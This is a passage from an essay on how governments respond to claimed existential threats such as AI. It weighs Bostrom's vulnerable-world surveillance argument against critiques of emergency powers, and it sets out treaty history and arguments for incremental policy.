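Even if catastrophe is likely, a given measure may also be unlikely to prevent it. One researcher or donation may have a one-in-a-billion chance or less of changing the outcome. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* compares such efforts with voting, where one person's chance of deciding the result is also very small, yet few people regard voting as a Pascal's mugging. But voters know roughly how elections work and can estimate their chance from past results. Nobody has comparable data for most proposals about superintelligence.

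One way to tell the cases apart is to count only the benefit to people alive today. A ban that would plausibly reduce the risk by several percentage points easily passes this test, but a scheme with a one in a trillion chance of helping would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. The scheme looks worthwhile only if that benefit is multiplied by 10¹⁶.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the fullest argument for extreme powers, without relying on astronomical numbers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

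Bostrom's main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. No government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to use such a weapon and could not be deterred, so hundreds of cities could be lost.

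Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Because this threshold is well below extinction, people with no particular view about the far future can also find the argument persuasive.

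| Type of vulnerability | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous damage | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
| Type 2b | Many people each gain from an act that does a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
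| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world safe. He thinks halting technological development everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours holding back particular technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. Changing people's motives would do little about Type 1. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce that risk by only 5% or 10%, because doing so with a new weapon might take hundreds of such people or only one. The other two ways are policing that can stop almost any attempt at mass destruction, and global governance that can make states cooperate when the stakes are highest.

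Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software flags suspicious activity to officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Governments might have to build it before a dangerous invention appears, since they could have only hours or days of warning.

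AI fits this argument less well than bioweapons do. Bostrom's example is a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or let a more reckless rival go first. He classes this as Type 2a and doubts that watching citizens more closely would help. It might even worsen conflict between states. So someone who mainly fears a race between AI companies or governments will find in the paper a case for a strong international agreement, but hardly any case for freedom tags.

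Bostrom also qualifies the argument heavily. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, that is a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but other reasons may outweigh it. He names some of these, including the danger that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion and that a captured world government could permanently end political progress. He leaves them largely unexamined and does not judge the overall balance. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

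On the four-part test for a totalising response, his proposal comes out as follows:

1. **Stated scope:** partly. The police would have to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the global institution would need power only over the gravest matters. But the cameras would record everything everyone did.
2. **End date or review:** no. A vulnerability can close when protective technology arrives, but Bostrom wants a general defence against inventions that nobody has foreseen, so no event would signal that the system was no longer necessary.
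3. **Outside check:** partly. He suggests that several independent parties should have to approve the system's use. He also accepts that, as far as this argument goes, one dominant superpower could impose safety on everyone else, and then nobody would be able to stop it.
4. **A cost at which supporters would give it up:** yes in principle, because he leaves the final balance open, but he names no figure.

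The argument is therefore not totalising, although a government could easily build something totalising from it. The institution would outlast the paper's qualifications.

### Response risk and the two destinies

Cremer and Kemp set out their criticism in the first version of *Democratising Risk*, in 2021. They take the idea of response risk from climate science, where assessments of a danger include the possible harm from people's reactions to it. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, and might not look catastrophic on its own. But if a war then stopped the spraying for a long time, temperatures would rise rapidly. An assessor who studied only the warming, or only the particles, would miss this danger. Cremer and Kemp think most work on existential risk makes this kind of mistake, because it lists hazards and neglects the harm that remedies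 could do.

Cremer and Kemp also object that under the dominant school of thought, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", humanity has only two possible futures, full technological development or existential catastrophe. Bostrom's earlier definition of existential risk counts a permanent failure to develop technology as a catastrophe, even if people live peacefully and fairly for a billion years. Anyone who accepts this has to build dangerous inventions and then control people tightly enough to survive them. Cremer and Kemp would rather stop some of the inventions, and ask why bans should be less feasible than speeding up and slowing down many technologies in exactly the right order. Their own remedies can thus be very large, but they object to unchecked power and to a small group of experts choosing everyone's risks.

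Finally, they think would-be autocrats could easily co-opt this reasoning, as Stalin twisted Marx's ideas, because fear of extinction is a powerful excuse for emergency powers. They doubt that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and point out that those who control surveillance are often the states, armies and technology companies that create the hazards. This last objection is especially strong for AI, since the companies building the most powerful systems would probably also supply the software for watching everyone else.

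Some of this is unfair to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Cremer and Kemp call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which ignores that his argument is conditional and that he prefers to start small. He also discusses response risk, warning that a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" would be dangerous even if nobody intended to use it that way. But the box of policy implications at the front of his paper, which busy officials are more likely to read than the rest, mentions worldwide surveillance without mentioning tyranny.

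Many people who accept that the stakes are extreme, including Amodei, Barak and MacAskill, reject extreme measures. This is good evidence that the reasoning doesn't have to lead to authoritarian politics, but weaker evidence about how a frightened government would act on it.

The best reply to Cremer and Kemp is that an expected value calculation can include caution about extreme measures. If a remedy might ruin the future, its expected value should be lower. This approach works surprisingly well for permanent harms.

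### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. A government proposes controls that would reduce this chance to 8% but create a 3% chance of permanent worldwide tyranny. Let extinction be a loss of 1, a good future a loss of 0, and tyranny a loss of *t*, which depends on how bad life under the regime would be compared with extinction.

The expected loss is 0.10 without the controls and 0.08 + 0.03*t* with them, so the controls are worth having only if *t* is below two-thirds.

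| How bad permanent tyranny is, compared with extinction | Expected loss with the controls | Better than 0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% as bad | 0.0815 | Yes |
| Half as bad | 0.095 | Yes |
| Two-thirds as bad | 0.10 | Equal |
| Just as bad | 0.11 | No |
| One and a half times as bad | 0.125 | No |

Someone who imagines tyranny as a stuffy, conformist world state might put it near the top of the table and accept the controls, while someone who imagines endless terror might think it worse than extinction and refuse them. A person who counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, and wants only to make such catastrophes less likely, should also refuse, because the controls raise the total risk from 10% to 11%.

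The answer depends heavily on the 3% chance of tyranny, which is the hardest number to estimate. If the real figure is 6%, the controls are worthwhile only if tyranny is less than a third as bad as extinction. The comparison should also include the risk of tyranny without the controls. Bostrom suggests that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. If inaction carried a 2% chance of such a panic ending in permanent tyranny, and the controls removed that chance, they would add only one percentage point to the overall risk of tyranny and would be worth having unless tyranny were more than twice as bad as extinction. Bostrom accepts that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth taking in return for general protection. Cremer and Kemp would reasonably ask who chose the numbers, since a government that wants the powers has an incentive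 to underestimate the risk of tyranny.

The two-thirds figure stays the same whether the future holds 10 billion lives or 10⁵⁴, because a larger future increases the losses from extinction and from permanent tyranny in the same proportion. High stakes alone therefore don't favour permanent, unchecked power. They seem to do so only when someone counts the full loss from the catastrophe but leaves out the permanent harm that the remedy might cause.

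In this calculation, very high stakes outweigh even severe temporary harms. If the controls also meant imprisoning a million innocent people for ten years, that harm would be tiny compared with the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, and including response risk would change the total little unless the prisons also made lasting tyranny more likely. People who want to rule out such measures have to reject one of the earlier steps, either by doubting the astronomical figures or by holding that some acts are wrong whatever the total. The step to unlimited permanent power is easier to reject, because even someone who accepts every earlier step has to consider what that power might destroy.

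## What governments have done under threats they called existential

Governments that believe survival is at stake often take new powers, and some of those powers outlast the danger. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp describe this as a "stomp reflex", in which leaders in a crisis use emergency powers to tighten their authority and hide how they use it. They argue that mass panic, which leaders often cite to justify such powers, is a myth, and that the people in charge are more likely to panic or to exploit the crisis. If they are right, calling AI a threat to everyone's survival is politically risky even if it is true.

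### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Securitisation means moving an issue out of ordinary politics by presenting it as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, it involves a speaker, a threat, an audience and an exceptional measure. The process runs roughly like this:

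1. Someone with authority, such as a president or a leading scientist, raises the alarm.
2. The speaker presents the danger as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the nation but sometimes all of humanity.
3. An audience whose consent matters, such as voters or a parliament, accepts this description.
4. The government takes measures that the audience would normally reject, such as detention without trial.

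Many attempts fail at the third step. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), but the European Union went on regulating AI through its ordinary legislative process.

The theory is about how people treat a danger, not how large it is. About 3,000 people died in the 11 September 2001 attacks and about 42,000 died on American roads that year, but only the attacks were treated as a matter of national survival. This doesn't show that the alarm was baseless, since terrorists, unlike the causes of road accidents, can plan to kill more people.

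Officials can also treat something as a security problem without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish a logic of threat, in which an enemy or imminent danger justifies exceptional action, from a logic of risk, in which officials look for conditions that could lead to harm and add safety margins. In ordinary politics, people weigh the problem against other goals. An all-or-nothing framing of AI leaves little room for such weighing, so in theory it should favour the logic of threat.

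### American powers that outlived the alarm

The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. It let the American government tap phones and demand records more easily, and Cremer and Kemp note that it allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution. The government also cited the Act as its basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Snowden also exposed PRISM, a programme for collecting data from internet companies. PRISM rested on a separate law that Congress passed in 2008, though Cremer and Kemp describe it as the most notable part of today's surveillance network, which they say the Patriot Act broadly underpins.

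The mistake does little harm to their argument, since Congress was still widening surveillance powers seven years after the attacks. But they leave out a safeguard in the Patriot Act, which set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two for limited periods, including the one behind the phone records programme. In 2015, after Snowden's disclosures and a court ruling against the programme, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let both provisions lapse. The expiry dates did eventually make a difference, although most of the temporary powers became permanent.

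Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI because they really could destroy civilisation. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Cremer and Kemp see this power as a profoundly autocratic response to the threat of sudden war, and cite the scholar Elaine Scarry, who calls it a "thermonuclear monarchy".

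But the rule began as a restraint. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered the armed forces to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission, which took the decision away from the generals. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities in about half an hour, a president under attack would have no time to consult Congress, so the same rule left the president to decide alone. The rule has no end date and has outlasted the Cold War, and nobody outside the executive branch can stop an order. It therefore fails two of the four questions that help to identify a totalising response.

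Nuclear secrecy has also lasted. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless officials release it. Cremer and Kemp, drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein, argue that secrecy did little to stop the spread of the bomb but weakened democratic control over the military and its suppliers. The claim about the bomb's spread is hard to test, because although spies gave the Soviet Union the design of an American bomb, secrecy may still have slowed countries with fewer spies.

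The United States remained a democracy throughout the Cold War, though power in one area went nearly unchecked. Some countries have lost their democracy entirely. Cremer and Kemp cite Germany's Weimar Republic, where rule by emergency decree had become normal before the Nazis took over. German leaders used those decrees mainly against political and economic turmoil at home, and emergency powers may be more dangerous in that setting than under a threat from outside.

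### Emergency powers across many countries

In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) count at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali use another dataset and identify 115 of its 853 declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Governments were more likely to break the rules after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies broke them more often than democracies. Lawful emergencies can also do lasting damage, so legality is only a partial test. Still, rules seem to restrain governments somewhat. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) suggest that even governments installed by military coups respect some constitutional limits on when they may declare an emergency.

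Cremer and Kemp make the stronger claim that emergency powers can worsen the crisis itself. They rely on a study of natural disasters, which are useful evidence because governments don't cause them to gain power. Some governments do exploit disasters afterwards. When a hurricane hit the Dominican Republic in the early 1930s, for example, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and used the crisis to entrench a dictatorship.

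The study covers up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, with up to 1,511 observations, each for one country in one year. It includes only years in which disasters affected at least one in a thousand inhabitants. The researchers scored each constitution on two scales. One measures how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who can do it, who must agree and on what grounds. The other measures what the government gains by declaring one, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press.

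They then compared the number of deaths, allowing for factors including the number of people affected and the country's population, income, type of government, region and earlier disaster deaths. More people died in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this link. After severe disasters, governments with more emergency powers also tended to commit more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall.

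This study is weaker evidence for a stomp reflex than it first appears. Cremer and Kemp, who cite an earlier version, describe it as counting the emergency provisions that governments used. The published version counts the powers that constitutions grant, and it finds no significant difference between governments that declared an emergency and those that didn't. If extra deaths go together with powers that nobody invoked, something other than the powers may be responsible. Perhaps governments that neglect flood victims also tend to have constitutions that give them wide powers. The researchers found no sign that disaster-prone countries adopt such constitutions more often, but they mostly compared different countries and could not rule out every other difference between them as the cause.

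The study covers floods, earthquakes and epidemics, and speed and central command might matter more in a war or an AI takeover. Still, it found no sign that emergency powers save lives, which is what people who seek them usually promise.

### Threats to the nation and threats to humanity

Governments can respond to an existential threat badly without suspending anyone's rights. The political scientist Nathan Sears, in work from 2023, asked why the most powerful states so often fail to deal with dangers to all of humanity. He examined attempts at macrosecuritisation, in which the speaker presents a danger as a threat to humanity as a whole. His ten cases were:

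- the international control of atomic energy
- the spread of nuclear weapons
- biological weapons
- the ozone hole
- nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause
- global warming
- the prohibition of nuclear weapons
- AI
- the climate emergency
- the loss of biodiversity.

In each case, Sears found two competing accounts of the danger. Leaders who think humanity is under threat naturally favor restraint by all states, while those who think their nation is under threat naturally try to get ahead of its rivals. He found that the view of the danger as a national threat usually prevails, and that the resulting race often makes the danger worse. Attempts to limit biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons, ozone loss and the risk of nuclear winter succeeded at least partly.

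The clearest failure is the first attempt to control the atomic bomb. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*). Baruch proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country, with no veto to protect states that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto over punishment. The talks stalled, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

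A later paper in the *European Journal of International Relations* builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons became so hard to remove. When scientists invented the bomb, leaders disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, alliances and military plans depended on the weapons. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn what a technology will do only after it has become hard to control.

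According to the paper, nuclear deterrence probably makes major wars rarer but much more destructive. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the danger on to the next. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, for example, leaders could reasonably expect to leave office before one happened, but the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they felt unable to do anything about it.

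Sears's explanation has two weaknesses. He counts an attempt as a failure when states don't do enough to reduce the danger, so it is partly true by definition that failed attempts leave humanity at risk. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Leaders may talk about national survival because a technology could decide a war, in which case changing the language would achieve little. The ozone layer was easier to protect partly because no government feared that the chemicals damaging it would help a rival win a war.

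Lewis-Jones wants states to put humanity's survival first, but he argues that they will do so only if they come to see it as part of their own national security. If he is right, people who warn that AI threatens humanity also have to persuade each government that its own country would be safer if everyone held back.

### Agreements that came out of alarm

Alarm has sometimes produced limited agreements that lasted. By the early 1960s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. Ten months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty let them keep their weapons and continue testing underground. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force,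 because several states that must ratify it have not.

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, was thinning badly every spring. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals responsible. The treaty provides for regular scientific reviews, and governments soon tightened it to require a complete phase-out. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

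The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and a 1976 convention then banned the hostile use of weather modification. Cremer and Kemp, who cite this example, think the ban has held back further research.

| Proposal | What states had to give up | Could rivals detect cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's plan for atomic energy, 1946 | National control of a decisive weapon | Only with inspectors inside each country | No agreement |
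| Partial ban on nuclear tests, 1963 | Tests above ground, in space and under water | Yes, mostly from a distance | The three signatories moved their tests underground |
| Ban on biological weapons, 1972 | Weapons that American planners thought of little use | Rarely, as the treaty has no inspectors | The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that industry was learning to replace | Fairly well, through trade figures and air samples | CFC production almost ended |

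In these cases, governments agreed when they had to give up something they could manage without, and the agreements worked best when each government could see whether the others were complying. The treaty on biological weapons met the first condition but not the second, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. The level of alarm doesn't explain the results, since Baruch described a danger at least as great as the ozone hole and won no agreement.

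The same conditions help explain why some alarms lead to little action. Britain's House of Commons and the European Parliament declared a climate emergency in 2019, but neither declaration gave the government new powers. Cutting carbon emissions affects almost every part of an economy, and each country bears the cost of its own cuts while sharing the benefit with every other country. The pattern is a reasonable guide but not a firm rule, because it rests on a few cases that differ in many other ways.

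On this evidence, AI will be harder to govern by agreement than CFCs were. Governments expect AI to bring military and economic power, and they can't inspect a model from a distance the way they can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere. A narrow agreement on one dangerous practice would be more likely to succeed than a demand that states give up AI altogether.

### AI as a matter of national security

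The best-known case for treating AI as a national security problem is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and now runs an investment firm. Aschenbrenner expects the American government to end up in charge of building superintelligence, in an effort like the Manhattan Project, and thinks no start-up could handle the job. He believes America must win because a dictatorship that got there first could dominate everyone else. He also argues that a comfortable lead would make development safer, because the leading country could slow down at the most dangerous stage, whereas a lead of only weeks would force it to rush.

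A critic who draws on Sears's work calls this national securitisation. He counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". Aschenbrenner also writes that he worries most about an adversary such as China stealing a model that can automate AI research. The critic mainly worries that such talk creates the race it describes. Once leaders believe that national survival depends on being first, a pause or a joint international project looks like surrender, and a plan to slow down later is easy to abandon.

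Word counts are poor evidence of an essay's effects, and China would be building advanced AI even if Aschenbrenner had written nothing. But the worry about slowing down later is serious. A lead makes the world safer only if whoever holds it is willing to slow down and lose some of it, and the nuclear race gives little reason to expect that. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not secure an agreement to control them.

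Official language about AI has been more varied. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts by American government bodies, technical experts and the press, labelling passages by theme and counting how often themes appeared together. Regulation appeared with risk 66 times, with threat 7 times and with an adversary once, while militarisation appeared with an adversary 18 times. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly treated AI as a source of risks to manage, and many of the scientific groups described a danger to all of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks leads to more lasting and cooperative policies than naming enemies. This is plausible, but they studied what people wrote and did not test how the policies turned out.

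Bareis and colleagues, who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, think stories of catastrophe are already shaping policy and producing "political lock-in effects". Their examples include von der Leyen's speech and a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm. However, testing and liability are ordinary regulatory tools, and the governor vetoed the bill. In terms of securitisation theory, lawmakers heard the warnings, but no exceptional measure resulted.

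The Trump administration has since given security agencies a larger role in AI policy. On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In his post, quoted in full in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump gave it the task of coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World". The force's other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The announcement followed a voluntary accord under which, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), AI companies would in effect police themselves.

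The force has few known powers. The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump has not said what its powers are, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration does not present it as a regulator. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report would be due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Under its charter, the force must also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and recommend better responses "under existing authorities", according to Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force*.

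Other departments have followed. The Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate AI cases and act as its main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that prosecutors should tell the task force, when asked, about AI investigations they want to open and charges they plan to bring. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, whose head wants "decisive military superiority across every domain". But The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that Marine Corps guidance on the new terminology leaves the rules on privacy and responsible use unchanged.

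So far this looks much more like the race Sears describes than the authoritarian turn Cremer and Kemp fear. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". After the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an office, Clayton called winning the race "a national security prerogative", according to *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026). Trump has said he doesn't want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI, Reuters reports, and he has resisted stricter regulation because a slowdown could help Chinese companies. In this case, alarm about national survival has given companies a reason to ask for fewer limits, and the government has taken hardly any new control over citizens.

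That could change. The News reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal the force would consider what steps Congress might take, and that he compared the oversight he has in mind to the risk models banks developed with their regulators. This is closer to the logic of risk than most of what he says in public. But he also runs the intelligence community, and ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026) reports that he noted his office dates from the aftermath of September 2001. Congress created it three years after the attacks, with no expiry date.

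## Why small steps can outperform large plans

The abuse of emergency powers is a reason to distrust some large measures, but it doesn't show that small ones work. The arguments for small steps come mostly from people who studied ordinary government and organisations. There are several, each based on different facts, so some may apply to AI even if others don't.

### Finding out what went wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper contrasted two ways of reforming a society in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In "piecemeal social engineering", a government changes one institution, compares the result with what it expected, and adjusts. In "utopian" engineering, it rebuilds the whole society to a blueprint. Every reform has unintended effects. A government that changes one thing and gets a bad result has a fair idea of the cause, but if it changes ten things at once, the cause could be any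 one of them or any combination, which makes 1,023 possible explanations.

Popper also worried about the power that a blueprint requires. A government can rebuild a whole society only if it can override everyone who objects, and the objectors are often the people who have noticed the mistakes. China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, is an example. The Communist Party moved hundreds of millions of peasants into communes within months. Local officials, afraid of seeming disloyal, exaggerated their harvests, and the state relied on their reports when it took grain. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and continued it, and tens of millions of people died in the resulting famine.

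The same party later reformed farming in roughly the way Popper recommended. In the late 1970s some villages in Anhui province let each household farm its own plot and keep what it grew above a quota. Harvests rose, officials let other places try it, and by 1984 nearly all of rural China had adopted the system. National grain output grew by about a third in six years, although higher state purchase prices also helped. The party kept its monopoly on power throughout, so step-by-step reform evidently doesn't need a democracy, though it does need leaders who allow bad news to reach them.

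Popper thought piecemeal reforms could be bold. Even a constitutional reform could count as piecemeal, as long as people could compare its results with its aims and correct it.

### Agreement without shared values

*The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959) begins with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and score every possible policy against the list. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, called this the root method and thought nobody could carry it out. It would take a vast inquiry into what citizens value, and most people don't know how much unemployment they would accept for lower inflation until they face a particular choice. In practice, officials use what he called the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons".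 They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, and come back to the question later.

Small steps make agreement easier, because people can support the same measure for different reasons. Lindblom's example was the extension of old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals in Congress supported it because they wanted a stronger federal welfare system, while conservatives hoped it would weaken the unions' demands for private pensions. Similarly, someone who fears human extinction and someone who fears fraud could both vote to make AI companies report break-ins by their agents.

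An official who compares only three options will overlook many consequences, but Lindblom expected other people to catch them. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, he argued that every important interest has a watchdog, so bargaining between many groups often protects more values than any single analyst could. This is the weakest part of his theory, because future generations have few lobbyists while technology companies have many. Lindblom later argued, in *Politics and Markets* (1977), that business has a privileged position because governments depend on it for jobs and growth. A compromise on AI that satisfies every group involved in the bargaining may still neglect the people who would suffer most from a mistake.

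### Weick's small wins

Even people with good information have to be calm enough to use it. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick, in *Small Wins* (1984), argues that experts often describe social problems as huge to make people act, but that this makes people respond less effectively.

One reason small steps can outperform large plans is bounded rationality, the limit on how much information people can take in and use. Weick describes cities that hire more police to fight crime. The money comes out of schools and job training, which increases poverty and then crime. Someone who sees the problem as one big circle can't find a place to start.

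The other reason is arousal, or how keyed up a person is. Under the Yerkes–Dodson law, performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, and it starts falling earlier on difficult tasks. Highly aroused people notice fewer details. They fall back on the habits they learned first, lose the skills they learned most recently, and treat new situations as more like old ones than they are.

Weick thinks alarm can help people who already know what to do and have practised it thoroughly, which is why fire drills are useful. When nobody knows what to do, he prefers to call the situation a "mere problem". Nobody has a well-practised response to a misaligned superintelligence, so on his account an all-or-nothing warning would probably make people think less clearly about it. It might also push them towards familiar models such as the Manhattan Project.

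The framing of AI risk could plausibly have an effect of its own in this way, but the evidence is indirect. The Yerkes–Dodson law began with experiments on mice in 1908, and Weick concedes that later studies gave mixed support to the claim that arousal narrows attention. Legislatures also work over months, and the first alarm may fade in that time. Too little arousal can also be a problem. Weick admits that the public soon gets bored with most issues, and a calm description of AI risk might lead people to lose interest.

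His remedy is the small win, "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". One win may look trivial, but it changes the situation for the next. New allies bring their own ideas, money flows towards winners, and opponents adjust their habits. Opponents may also miss a small win, since they expect big effects to have big causes, and any loss they suffer is small. Each attempt is a small experiment that shows who will resist and which problem people could solve next. That problem is seldom the next logical step in a plan, so a series of small wins tends to look scattered until someone describes it afterwards.

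| Weick's example | Small win | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, early 1970s | Its first head put most of his mandate aside and sued five major cities over water pollution under an old law | Quick, visible progress that the agency could build on |
| Library of Congress, 1972 | Campaigners persuaded the library to stop cataloguing books on gay liberation under "abnormal" sexual relations | A new heading, varieties of sexual life |
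| Feminist campaign against sexist language | Writers and publishers changed particular words | Wide adoption with little objection |
| Alcoholics Anonymous | Members try to stay sober for the next 24 hours, or the next hour | A lifelong goal became manageable |
| DuPont rayon factories, 1929–1960 | Staff made minor technical changes, such as bringing in forklift trucks | More than two-thirds of the fall in production costs |
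| Pittsburgh Steelers football team, up to early 1980 | The team beat weak opponents consistently | 59 wins and 1 loss against losing teams, but only 29 wins and 26 losses against winning teams |

Weick uses a fable to explain why small wins last. Someone has to count 1,000 sheets of paper and loses count at every interruption. If the person counts straight through, an interruption can mean recounting 999 sheets. With finished stacks of 100, the person has to recount at most 108 items (nine stacks and 99 loose sheets). With stacks of ten inside the stacks of 100, the most is 27. Smaller stacks also make each count more likely to be finished. If the chance of an interruption is 1% at each sheet, someone counting straight through will succeed on about one attempt in 23,000, while someone counting a stack of ten will succeed nine times out of ten.

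The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written sexual equality into the American constitution, was all-or-nothing. It needed ratification by 38 states, and only 35 had ratified it by the 1982 deadline, so the constitution stayed as it was. But a later government can also repeal a modest rule, sometimes more easily than a famous one, so Weick goes too far when he writes that small wins "cannot unravel".

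He also chose examples that worked and did not compare them with small wins that produced no further progress. The football figures show little, because almost any strong team beats weak ones, and by February 1980 the Steelers had won four Super Bowls, the sport's biggest game. The lawsuits over water pollution depended on a much larger change, since President Richard Nixon had only just created the agency. Congress passed a sweeping law on air pollution in the same month.

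The rayon factories are the best evidence, because the economist Samuel Hollander measured the savings. At one plant, the cost of a pound of rayon fell from 53.51 cents in 1929 to 17.55 cents in 1951. Technical changes produced about three-quarters of the savings across the plants. Minor changes accounted for between 79% and 100% of those technical savings at four plants, and 46% at a fifth, which was new and made a different product. But Hollander found that minor improvements had almost stopped 10 to 15 years after a major change, so the small steps may have been using up possibilities that a large step had opened.

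### Von Neumann's case against master plans

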